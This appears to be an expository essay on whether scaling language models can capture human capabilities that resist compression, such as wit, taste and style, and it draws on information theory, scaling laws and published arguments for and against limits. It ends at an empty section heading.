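# Whether scaling can capture human capabilities that resist compression

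## What it means for a capability to be incompressible

Scaling, in machine learning, means building models with more parameters, more training data and more computation. Language models have improved a great deal this way, partly because a pattern learned from one text helps with millions of others. But wit, literary style, taste, craft judgement and knowledge of a particular person may consist largely of details that help with nothing else. If so, a model would have to learn each case separately. Whether scaling can capture such capabilities is in dispute, and much of the dispute is about compression, which has an exact meaning in information theory.

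The English past tense requires both compressible and incompressible knowledge. Most verbs follow one rule, which is to add *-ed*. In *Internal and External Dynamics in Language*, Cuskley, Pugliese and colleagues (2014) tracked verbs through 160 years of American English and found 3,596 roots in use in every decade, most of them regular. The number of regular verbs kept growing over the period, while the number of irregular ones barely changed. Because the rule covers most new verbs too, a learner who knows it can already form the past tense of verbs that nobody has coined yet. There are about 180 exceptions (sleep–slept, think–thought), according to *They played with the trade*, a brain-imaging study of past-tense verbs, and a learner has to learn those separately.

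By contrast, no rule gives the year a museum opened, and knowing one museum's year doesn't help predict another's. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions to measure how many facts a language model holds. It estimates that each founding year takes about 9 bits, enough to pick one year out of roughly 500. The total grows in proportion to the number of institutions, from 9,000 bits for a thousand to 90,000 for ten thousand.

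### What scaling buys

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training adjusts them so that the function predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text, the training data. The loss measures how badly it does: it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. As models grow, loss falls along a curve that Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, write as

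L(N) = E + A × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters, E is a floor, and A and α are constants fitted to the measurements. The same form fits the amount of training data. This is a power law: every tenfold increase in size removes the same fraction of the loss that lies above the floor.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the scaling exponent α is low in many language-model experiments, so large increases in compute can reduce loss only modestly. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the excess loss, and halving the excess takes about a million times the compute. These scaling laws are also not laws in the sense that physics has laws. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the exponents are not necessarily universal properties of the data.

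Prediction and compression are equivalent tasks. If a model gives the next token a probability P, an encoder can store that token in about log₂(1/P) bits, so a model with lower loss yields a shorter file. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of scaling on this equivalence, which also makes it easy to recast questions about what a model can learn as questions about how short a description can get.

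### Measuring the length of a description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the standard examples. Ten thousand 1s in a row have very low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. The digits of π look patternless, but their complexity is also very low because a short program can generate as many as needed. A long run of coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the run itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x.

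Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If y is a directory of museums and their founding years, the program for any one museum's founding year needs little more than a pointer to the right line. Whether something is incompressible therefore always depends on what is already known. A chef's judgement about a sauce might take a great many bits to convey to someone who has never cooked, but very few to convey to another chef.

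Entropy belongs to a source of outcomes and not to any single object. It is the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome when the probabilities are known:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. Grünwald and Vitányi write that, for data drawn from a computable distribution, entropy is roughly the expected Kolmogorov complexity. Li's 9 bits is an entropy figure that treats all years since 1500 as equally likely. Because institutions are concentrated in recent centuries, a well-informed guesser would need somewhat fewer bits.

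Neither measure separates noise from detail. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares pictures of animals with the same pictures after their pixels have been shuffled. Both take many bits to store, but a model trained on the intact pictures can learn complex features that are useful elsewhere, while one trained on the shuffled pictures learns almost nothing. To distinguish noise from detail, theorists split a description into a model and the bits that specify the data once the model is given. Pure noise has a trivial model ("every pixel is random"), so nearly all of its description is in the second part, whereas a richly detailed object needs a long model.

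Repetition also affects what can be compressed. A founding year that appears in only one document is indistinguishable from noise when the whole collection is compressed. If it appears in a hundred documents, storing it once in the model avoids encoding it a hundred times. A person's habits of phrase recur in the same way across everything they write, so they are worth learning even if nobody else shares them.

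### Shared structure plus a residual for each case

All of this fits into one line of bookkeeping. Take a capability that covers n instances, such as n facts, n authors' styles or n people's habits. Describe first whatever the instances have in common, which takes S bits. Then describe what is left over for each, which takes r bits on average, the per-instance residual:

total bits = S + n × r

The formula simplifies an identity that Wan (2025) applies to language models in *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws*. In that identity, the complexity of the data and model together equals the complexity of the model plus the complexity of the data given the model, up to a small logarithmic term. The simplification assumes that the leftovers share nothing. Any part that two of them share belongs in S.

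Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Let S be 100,000 bits and r be 10.

| Instances (n) | Shared structure (S) | Residuals (n × r) | Total | Bits per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 | 1,010 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,100,000 | 10.1 |

The residuals take up as many bits as the shared part S when n = S/r, which is ten thousand here. They make up 1% of the total description length at a hundred instances and 99% at a million. The average length per instance never drops below r, however large n gets. For regular verbs r is zero, so adding more of them doesn't increase the total, which includes a fixed amount for the irregulars. For founding years S is small, and each institution adds about 9 bits.

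Pan and colleagues offer the closest published counterpart to this account. In their theory, a model with limited capacity learns syntax first, because syntax recurs in every sentence, and then learns facts in order of how often they appear. They also trained models of different sizes on facts about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The small models learned only the most frequent facts, and only larger models could learn the rarer ones. In the terms used here, a growing model learns S early and then learns the residuals, starting with the most common.

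A smooth scaling curve doesn't show whether a model is learning regularities or memorizing the residual. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small models on random walks across a network of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 random links. Knowing one link doesn't help to predict another, and specifying the network takes roughly 11 bits per link, so the task is nearly all residual. Loss still fell along a power law. A steady fall in loss on human writing therefore isn't enough to show that a model is finding deep regularities, because memorizing many unrelated facts can produce a curve of the same shape.

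### Why nobody can prove that a particular thing is incompressible

The residual r is what remains once all the shared structure is known. A theorem shows that nobody can ever establish that they have found all of that structure.

*Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox* (Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan, 2016) gives a short version of the argument that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. If a procedure could go through all million-bit strings in order and find the first whose complexity is at least a million, then "the first million-bit string whose complexity is at least a million" would be a very short description of that string. But a string that complex has no short description, so no such procedure exists and Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed.

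Grünwald and Vitányi apply the same argument to proofs. Suppose a program lists the proofs of any sound system of axioms one after another, stops at the first proof that some million-bit string is incompressible, and prints that string. The program needs only enough bits to state the axioms and the number one million. If those come to much less than a million bits, the program is a short description of the string, so a sound system can't have proved the string incompressible. Finzi and colleagues, citing Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the field, write that the limit on such proofs is often no more than a few thousand bits. They contrast this with the terabytes of information that frontier models have encoded.

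People can lower the estimate. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) observes that every shorter encoding someone finds gives a better upper bound. An ordinary compression program such as gzip supplies one such bound, but it would barely compress the binary digits of π, and its output wouldn't show that a tiny program can print them all. Irregular verbs are a milder case. They look like a plain list of exceptions, but Cuskley and colleagues found that many of them fall into classes by sound and may follow minority rules of their own, so some of what looked like r was S.

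A short description doesn't guarantee that scaling will succeed, because a capability could in principle have one that no training run will ever find. Cryptographers use generators that stretch a short secret seed into a long output. The seed and the generator together describe the output completely, but if such generators really exist, as most cryptographers believe, no test that runs in a feasible time can tell the output from coin tosses. A learner with limited computing power therefore couldn't distinguish it from noise.

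The theorem still allows some firm statements. If the probability distribution of a source is known, its entropy is a lower bound on the average length of a description, so no method can compress fair coin tosses except by luck. But nobody knows the distribution that good jokes come from, so the claim that wit or taste is "inherently incompressible" is a hypothesis. It gains support when successively better methods fail to shorten the description, and loses support when one succeeds.

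### Human, incompressible, and finished

Being distinctly human and being incompressible are separate properties. The English past tense is distinctly human, but it compresses to a rule and a short list of exceptions. Random passwords are incompressible without being particularly human. Someone who argues that machines lack wit because wit is so human therefore hasn't shown that it is incompressible. They would also need a reason to think that one witty remark has little in common with the next.

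The complexity of a finished work is a poor guide to the complexity of the ability behind it. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on a computer-science blog, illustrates this with Wikipedia. Many possible articles on any topic would be as good as the existing one, so a description of the existing one has two parts: a program that describes the whole set of good articles, and the bits that identify this one within the set. Suppose an article takes 20,000 bits to specify exactly, and 2^15,000 articles would have served equally well. Then 15,000 of those bits only record which article was written and could be chosen at random, while the other 5,000 describe what a good article on the topic has to be.

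When the task is to write like a particular novelist, the instance is the novelist, and r is the number of bits needed to describe her habits beyond what all writers share, not the number of bits in her novels. The value of r also depends on how close the imitation must be, since convincing strangers takes fewer bits than convincing her editor.

An ability with low Kolmogorov complexity can also take a lot of computation to acquire. AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play by playing against itself, used no human games. Its rules and training procedure are short, so the trained system contains very little information by Kolmogorov's measure, which sets no limit on how long a program can run. Finzi and colleagues think this measure is clearly inadequate here, because the trained network is large and its skill took a great deal of computation to produce.

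### What "ceiling" can mean

People who say scaling will hit a ceiling may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

A hard limit is a level of performance that no amount of scale can pass. The essay *Infinite midwit* claims that a writer without subjective knowledge faces such a limit, which it describes as a wall that scaling cannot overcome. Barkeshli's random walks do have a hard limit, because the next step is partly random and no predictor can get its average loss below the entropy of the walk. The formula S + n × r doesn't imply a hard limit by itself, because the total is finite for any finite number of instances, and a large enough model could hold it if the bits appear somewhere in the training data.

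A practical limit is a level of performance that more scale could exceed, but only at a cost nobody can afford. Either a large n × r or a small exponent can create such a limit. In the example above, the exponent is so small that halving the excess loss takes a million-fold increase. Practical limits move when computing gets cheaper.

A recipe limit is a level that one training method cannot pass but another could. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) reports that, according to recent studies, most proposed changes to models and their training shift the scaling curve without changing its exponent. That evidence suggests the exponent has been hard to change with the methods people have tried. Other changes to the recipe avoid the storage problem. For example, a model that can look up museums in a directory has little need to store their founding years in its parameters.

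## The argument that scaling meets a limit

Several writers expect scaling to fall short on taste, wit or good prose, though none of them sets out the whole argument. In the terms of the formula S + n × r, it has four premises:

1. Scaling pays because a model learns shared structure once and then reuses it.
2. Some human capabilities consist mostly of per-instance residual.
3. Learning one instance of such a capability therefore helps little with the next.
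4. So the cost grows with the number of instances, and improvement slows or stops.

If improvement only slows, the limit is practical, but if it stops at every scale, there is either a hard limit or one specific to the training recipe.

### From shared structure to rising cost

The first premise has good theoretical support. Pan and colleagues derive a bound on how fast a learner's avoidable loss should fall when its training text combines grammar with facts, some common and many rare. The grammar part shrinks roughly as 1/D, where D is the amount of training data. The facts part shrinks roughly as 1/D^(1−d), where d lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when more of the facts are rare. If d is 0.5, ten times the data removes 90% of the grammar part but only 68% of the facts part, although both parts keep falling as data grows.

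The disagreement is over the second premise. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong defends something close to it by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Mathematics is highly compressible, and someone who forgets a theorem can often work it out again, but biology and history are endlessly detailed, and nobody can rederive a lost part from what remains. The commenter presumes that such details take up most of a language model's capacity, and argues that a model must learn them to predict text well.

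The commenter claims that the detail is irreducible, not that scaling must fail. If anything, that is a reason to scale, since the commenter thinks no simple trick can replace training a large network on all that detail. The commenter also doesn't discuss taste or wit, so someone would have to show separately that they resemble history more than mathematics.

Another participant objected that the success of large networks doesn't show that what they learn is complex, because a larger network may just give training more places to find a simple solution. A third replied that developers can't remove much of a well-trained language model without damaging it, and that a network can always use spare parameters to memorize something. The original commenter had also noticed that video models produce realistic frames that violate the basic laws of physics, even though those laws are short, while language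 models with under ten million parameters can learn English grammar. So a model's failure at something is weak evidence that the thing has no short description.

The third premise follows from the second almost by definition. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, work out what it implies in an extreme case. They imagine N questions, each with one of K possible answers chosen at random, so that no answer gives any clue to another. A learner sees the answers to M of them and has B bits of memory. Its error rate over all the questions must then satisfy

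error ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The first term covers answers that the learner saw but may have stored too coarsely. The second covers answers that it never saw and can only guess. In the first term, δ(B/M) is the lowest possible error rate with B/M bits per answer, and it reaches zero at log₂ K bits. With ten possible answers to each question, log₂ K is 3.32 bits, so a 160-bit memory holds about 48 answers. A learner that has seen 100 of 1,000 answers will get at least 81% of the questions wrong, however much memory it has.

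If the questions are related, so that each answer learned also settles four others, the same 100 answers cover 500 questions and the minimum error falls to 45%. Taste may well be closer to this case than to the random one, since readers can usually get some idea of a critic's verdict on one thriller from her verdict on another.

Developers behave somewhat as expected if the third premise is true. In a letter, *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng writes that when a laboratory wants a model to handle a particular programming language or a niche in finance, researchers often have to find or generate a lot of data. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments for practice. Ng adds that a model trained on the entire public web still struggles with certain writing styles that many editors could manage. But he also points out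 that people generalize much more widely from much less text. This suggests that the shared structure exists and that current training misses some of it, which would be a recipe limit. Ng expects the piecemeal work to keep producing rapid progress.

The fourth premise combines a claim about how much information must be stored with a claim about how often instances come up. The storage claim is correct, and *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) gets the same result for an artificial text built on random facts, where a compressor has to encode the content of each fact once. But a storage requirement that grows with n doesn't make improvement slow down. If all instances came up equally often, each addition to a model's memory would bring the same gain until the model had learned everything.

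Improvement slows because some instances come up more often than others. Far more texts mention the colour of the sky than the number of one man's house. Suppose there are a million instances, and the second most common occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. A model that has learned the ten most common handles 20% of what comes up. With the top hundred it handles 36%, and with the top thousand 52%. Each further 16 points requires learning ten times as many instances, but the model still reaches 100% when it has learned the full million.

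A model of a given size can also stop improving. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports, much as Pan and colleagues did, that a model may never learn a fact that is too rare for its size.

### Problems that nobody can score

Adam Mastroianni makes the boldest claim of a limit in *Infinite midwit*, basing it on a distinction between two kinds of intelligence rather than on compression. Objective intelligence is the ability to solve problems with clear boundaries and checkable answers, such as finding the cube root of 38,126. Subjective intelligence is the ability to deal with vague problems, such as how to live a good life. He thinks training can produce only the first, and that no amount of one converts into the other.

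Mastroianni describes a writer's words as a recipe from which readers assemble a feeling out of their own experience, and says that a computer can read the cookbook but can't taste the meal. He also gives a practical reason, which is that "you can't minimize what you can't measure." Taken literally, this is a claim that scaling has a hard limit.

The practical reason is weaker than it looks, because nobody has to score how alive a sentence is when a model learns to predict text. Training only compares the model's prediction with the word that came next. If Mastroianni's posts are in the training data, the model's errors on them count like any others. Measurement becomes difficult later, when developers want the model to prefer a good sentence to a merely likely one.

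His account of how he acquired his taste also counts against his argument. For five years he brought his doctoral advisor research ideas that bored the advisor, until he began to get bored with them first. The advisor's boredom worked as a training signal even though nobody quantified it, and what he learned from the failed ideas carried over to new ones. So the advisor's judgements shared a good deal of structure, contrary to the third premise.

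Mastroianni comes close to an argument from incompressibility when he remarks that no data centre contains his specific thoughts. That is surely true, and his next thought may be nearly all residual. But no other writer has his specific thoughts either, and a novelist can write well without them.

He concedes that a future model might write posts like his, only better, but says this would happen because somebody found a way of "hardening the squishy problems" and not because present trends continued. This concession narrows his claim from a hard limit to a limit of the current training recipe.

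Drago, in *The Future of Taste*, makes a more modest case from some of the same observations. He thinks it is harder to train models for creative work than for coding because there is less data, the output is subjective and feedback arrives slowly. A model would have to found a company and wait to find out whether the idea for it was any good. These are reasons to expect slow progress, and so a practical limit at most. Drago calls his examination uncertain and concedes at the end that an upcoming model may have better taste than everyone.

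### Taste as entropy

Linus Lee, who writes online as thesephist, argued in 2023 that being extremely good at a craft will stay valuable however large models become. He wrote that people at the top of any craft are tastemakers more than skilled hands, and that "taste is like entropy" in that a model can extract only so much taste from a limited dataset before starting to lose fidelity.

The comparison could describe either of two failures, which the formula from Wang and colleagues distinguishes. If the dataset contains too few judgements of taste, the learner has to guess the rest, and a bigger model won't help. More parameters will help if the dataset contains enough judgements but the model is too small to store them. Lee seems to mean a shortage of data, since he adds that data on human preferences will always be scarce. He also restricts the claim to the approach used at the time, in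 which developers train a model on internet text and then adjust it towards the behaviour they want. His version therefore supports a recipe limit, and also a practical limit as long as people's judgements remain expensive to collect.

It matters which data are scarce. *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about taste* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the writer Celine Nguyen, who notes that models have read at least 482,460 books. She still prefers stories by Lydia Davis and Jessi Jezewska Stevens, who have almost certainly read fewer. One reader's preference proves little about quality. But if she is right, the models have enough books but lack either a different kind of record or a better way of learning from the books they have.

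### Gaps that shrink and stay uneven

Average performance can hide where a model fails. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) tries to explain why a system answers one question well and gets a similar-looking one wrong. He places all tasks along a line and lets the correct answer vary at random along it, so that neighbouring tasks have similar answers but distant ones may not. The system has the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing a straight line between each pair of neighbouring points. Its expected squared error is largest halfway between two known points and averages X/6 over a gap of length X.

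More scale means more known points. With λ points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ. But a task picked at random falls in a gap that averages 2/λ, because long gaps take up more of the line. The mean error is therefore

(2/λ) × (1/6) = 1/(3λ)

Doubling the number of points halves the mean error, and in this model the expected error never rises on any task, but the relative unevenness stays the same. Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but someone crossing would still spend 80% of the walk on the long ones.

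An article on Econlib, an economics site, takes the model to mean that scaling improves the average without eliminating surprises or rare failures. That is right at any given scale, but for any size of error that matters to a user, the share of tasks with a larger error falls towards zero as λ grows. The model therefore supports at most a practical limit. It also assumes that a known answer helps with neighbouring tasks, so it describes capabilities with some shared structure, not a capability that is pure residual and gives the system nothing to interpolate between.

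One variation of the argument comes closer to implying a ceiling. Gans notes that real coverage is patchy, and that regions with few known points could stay hard even when the total is very large. If nearly all new training data concerned programming and almost none concerned comic timing, years of scaling could do little to improve a model's jokes. His follow-up, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), shows that an organization buying a system will lose more than the benchmark scores suggest if its most frequent tasks are those the system handles worst.

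### What each gain costs

The philosopher Toby Ord argues only from the resources that scaling requires and makes no claim about wit or taste. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, he takes the scaling curves that OpenAI reported in 2020 and defines accuracy as 1 divided by loss. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the parameters as the 13th and the training data as the 11th. The 20th power corresponds to the exponent of 0.05 in the earlier example, so doubling accuracy takes the same million-fold increase in compute.

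He observes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. He cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the required compute by about two-thirds each year, but he thinks they leave the exponent unchanged.

Ord doesn't conclude that scaling has a ceiling. An expensive gain can still be worth paying for, and he thinks the financial returns may rise much faster than the technical measures do. Revenue from each model could then fund the next until a practical limit was reached, when power, chips or training data ran out. He also says the current training recipe may itself be a limit, because people become generally intelligent without reading the entire internet, which suggests that some other method could scale far better.

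Ord's figures describe the average loss over all kinds of text, so they can't show which capabilities are improving slowly. The same curve could come from a model that was getting much better at arithmetic and hardly any better at jokes. He also notes that the curve in the later Chinchilla study flattens faster than a power law, and he interprets this as even worse scaling. But the curve would bend in the same way if the loss had a floor, set by the part of text that nobody could predict. Near that floor, no method could halve the total loss, even if the model were still closing the remaining gap.

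### From rising cost to a ceiling

Even if all four premises are true, they only show that the resources required grow with n. The total is still finite, and people may be able to supply it. Suppose that a thorough account of one person's habits took a million bits, which is an invented figure. Accounts of eight billion people would come to one petabyte, which fits on the disks of a single data centre. Putting the same bits into a model's parameters would take far more resources, but the argument needs a fifth premise to show that scaling meets a limit.

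One candidate premise is that capturing the remaining instances costs more than anyone will pay. That depends on an instance's value as well as its cost, and each instance in the long tail matters to few people. It also depends on how many parameters it takes to store a fact, which researchers dispute. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that a model's width needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of facts. It attributes earlier findings of proportional growth partly to training too limited to fill the models to capacity. In any case, this premise gives only a practical limit.

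Another possible reason for a limit is that nobody has recorded the information. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post on the blog of the ICLR machine-learning conference, Anna Rogers contrasts text with games. A program can generate as many games as it needs by playing them, but someone has to write a text before a model can train on it. She adds that text written by other models doesn't solve this, because those models depend on the same human knowledge. An editor who cuts a paragraph, for example, seldom writes down why. Her unrecorded reasons are like the unseen answers in the formula from Wang and colleagues, where extra memory makes no difference.

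This premise implies a real ceiling for any model that learns only from existing text. The ceiling is usually a recipe limit, because a developer could interview the editor or let a model work alongside her. It would be a hard limit for someone who died and left no trace of their habits, since no method can recover information that no longer exists.

The cost of checking output could also limit scaling. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so the main constraint on growth becomes how much people can afford to verify. Mastroianni's point about measurement is more defensible in this form. A good reader can judge a short story, but judging it takes her time, and training might need a very large number of such judgements. The limit would again be practical, and it would move if a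 cheaper judge reliably agreed with her.

The number of instances might also keep growing. Pan and colleagues build this into their theory, in which a larger body of text keeps adding new knowledge. If new people, styles and jokes appeared faster than developers could scale up their models, the models would cover a shrinking share of them. This would be weak evidence of a limit specific to machines, because comedians don't know next year's jokes either, and they manage by reusing what they learned from old ones.

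Some theorists argue that scaling meets a limit because part of any good piece of work cannot be predicted from everything that came before it. Their argument does not rely on counting instances.

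## The argument that enough data and parameters suffice

The case for scaling starts from the fact that a model can store what it can't compress. If a million people have random ten-digit telephone numbers, no pattern shortens the list, but at about 33 bits each, the numbers fit in about 4 megabytes.

Supporters of scaling need three further claims to extend this to wit or taste: that what a witty person knows comes to a finite number of bits, that a general learning method can acquire those bits without anyone writing them out, and that training keeps rewarding a model for acquiring them. If all three are true and the bits are in the data, more scale will eventually be enough.

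A model that only stores existing phone numbers and jokes can't supply a new subscriber's number or a new joke, so the argument is stronger if the model also stores a comedian's habits of mind.

### Minds too complex to write down

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system with rewards), made the best-known case for general methods in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He finds the same pattern across 70 years of AI research in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped only for a while. As computation became cheaper, programs that relied on search and learning overtook theirs. In 1997 a chess program used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had worked on the game's special structure. The same happened in Go 20 years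 later, where learning from self-play also mattered.

Sutton also concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He thinks developers should therefore stop looking for simple ways to describe space, objects or other agents, and should build in only the general methods that can find and capture such complexity. Here Sutton nearly concedes that human abilities consist largely of residual. But he thinks programs can learn this complexity even though programmers can't write it all down.

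Sutton's cases have features that help learning and that taste may lack. In chess and Go, self-play supplies all the training examples a program needs, and the rules determine who won. Speech and vision have no such rules, but people mostly agree on which word someone said, and developers could collect huge training sets. Sutton's history doesn't include a case in which training examples were scarce and good judges disagreed about the answer.

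Sutton also does not think language models are the right general method, and he called them a dead end in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. The host summarizes his position this way: language models can't learn on the job, so they will need a new architecture however far developers scale them. That would be a recipe limit. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask replies that imitating human text saves an extraordinary amount of computation, because a system that learned everything from scratch would in effect have to rerun evolution. If Trask is right, a model that imitates good critics benefits from what those critics took decades to learn.

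### Finite brains and finite experience

People acquire wit and taste with finite brains in finite lifetimes. The knowledge that makes a comedian funny can't take up more bits than her brain can hold, so the amount of information can't by itself set a hard limit on scaling.

*A critique of pure learning*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), gives figures for a rough estimate of the information in a brain's wiring. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with more than a thousand connections. Identifying the neuron a connection leads to takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so 10^14 connections take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 460 terabytes, which two dozen large hard disks could hold. Recording each connection's strength would add a few bits per connection. Most of this detail presumably has nothing to do with a person's jokes, and the psychologist Thomas Landauer's estimate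 of what a person remembers over a lifetime is far smaller.

Her experience is finite too. If she took in a million bits a second (an assumed figure) for 16 hours a day over 30 years, the total would be about 6 × 10^14 bits, or 80 terabytes.

The argument is sound, but it bounds r, not n. A comedian has one sense of humour and knows perhaps a few hundred people well, so her brain's capacity doesn't show that anyone could afford a model covering billions of people.

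Much of what she knows may also never have been written down, like the editor's reasons for cutting a paragraph. Her existence therefore proves that some finite system can learn to be witty, but not that training on text can produce such a system.

### What a genome can hold

The bound is much tighter for whatever people are born with. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it takes 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation*, a neuroscience paper, compares this to the contents of an old compact disc. Everyone has two copies of the genome, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 450 times as much space. The genome's 775 megabytes must therefore encode any inborn talent for wit along with the instructions for the rest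 of the body.

The inborn differences between two people take up even less space. Their genomes differ at roughly one position in a thousand, and a list of those three million differences comes to about 5 megabytes.

Specifying the human brain's wiring would take about 600,000 times as many bits as the genome has, so the genome can't list the connections and must instead contain rules for growing them. Zador calls this compression the genomic bottleneck. A short rule can wire up an enormous network, since "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, few enough for its genome to list.

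Such rules leave an animal much to learn. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and Zador suggests that innate circuitry provides the scaffolding for each person to learn particular faces. In the formula S + n × r, the genome supplies part of S, and experience supplies the residuals.

Zador and his colleagues later tested whether a very small description could produce a working network (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They trained a network with 636,010 parameters to recognize handwritten digits, and a set of much smaller networks, with 1,973 parameters in all, to act as its genome. The small networks took labels for any two neurons in the large network and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers alternated between training the large network and fitting the small ones to it. A large network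 built from the small networks' output recognized 94% of new digits before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. With only 613 parameters in the genome, it still recognized 79%. On the video game BeamRider, performance stayed nearly perfect at more than 3,500-fold compression.

A network's size can greatly exceed the amount of information its ability requires. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) similarly reports that, with ordinary training, the simpler of two tasks produced weights that were harder to compress within each part of the network.

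Shuvaev and colleagues also found which parts of a network were useful for a new task. They trained one on photographs of airplanes, cars, cats and other subjects, compressed it 92-fold, and used the result as the starting point for learning to read house numbers. The compressed network helped as much as the uncompressed one. The early layers contained features that both tasks could use, but transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random connections. Those layers were specific to the photographs, much like a residual. The researchers worked with digits, photographs, video games and a simulated running animal, so it remains open how far anyone could compress a network that writes well.

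One good reply to the genome bound is that a genome does nothing without a cell to read it and a body to grow in. The 775 megabytes therefore limit only the conditional complexity of what is innate, given the machinery of a fertilized egg, which someone building a model doesn't have. This reply may matter less for wit than for biology in general. Zador sees no evidence that human brains use fundamentally different principles from mouse brains, so mice, which lack wit, probably share most of that machinery.

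The bound also doesn't include the search needed to find the rules, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure it. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and, by Zador's description, countless quadrillions of individuals to find them.

The largest gap in the argument concerns what people learn from experience. *Lost in translation* cites 10^14 bits as a conservative estimate of the complexity of a brain before birth. The genome could supply less than 0.01% of that, and the paper concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ between people. Some of these differences are probably noise, but others may record what a particular chef learned from particular sauces. The size of the genome does not limit this kind of knowledge, which is what people have in mind when they doubt scaling.

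Zador doubted that merely scaling up the methods of 2019 would match even a mouse or a spider, and argued that a machine with human abilities would need a structure similar to a brain's. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) similarly suggests that systems with little training data may benefit from built-in structure. Both claims concern limits of the recipe being scaled.

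### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can demand more than writing it did, so a model trained on human writing need not be limited to the capabilities of the humans who wrote it.

Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The page's creator only had to pick primes and multiply them. To predict the page, a model has to factor each product, which is so hard for large primes that widely used encryption relies on that difficulty. The results section of a scientific paper is a less artificial example. The researchers wrote down what happened in their experiment, whereas the model has to work out what would happen.

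Yudkowsky also imagines someone making up nonsense words, which takes her no effort. But to give her next invented word a 20% chance, even a predictor trained on her entire social media history would need an extraordinarily detailed model of her. Training on prediction therefore rewards a model for learning what is peculiar to each writer, and it keeps rewarding improvement beyond the level of an average human, or even a very clever one.

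The size of that reward depends on how much the person has written. Suppose a columnist has written a million tokens, and a model that knew her habits would save a tenth of a bit on each one. Learning her habits would shorten the overall description if they took fewer than 100,000 bits to record. For someone who has posted only a thousand tokens, the same saving per token comes to 100 bits, so hardly anything about them is worth learning.

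Several readers accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion but objected to his reasoning. In a comment on the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly reveals little about a system that does it imperfectly. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the other's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games hasn't learned to do anything difficult. Another commenter added that a system with limited resources wouldn't devote much of them to predicting nonsense words, because it could reduce its errors more by using them elsewhere.

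Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human" drew the most criticism. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* explains that human brains may also learn by predicting, in their case the next sensory input. No human does that perfectly either. One reviewer wrote that Yudkowsky retreated in the comments to the narrower claim that being human isn't enough to do the model's task.

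Yudkowsky needs only the narrower claim to show that human text doesn't limit models trained on it to human ability. But rewarding a model for learning something doesn't guarantee that it will learn it. He says that a GPT obviously won't factor the products of large primes, however clearly its training rewards it for doing so.

### How compressible culture is

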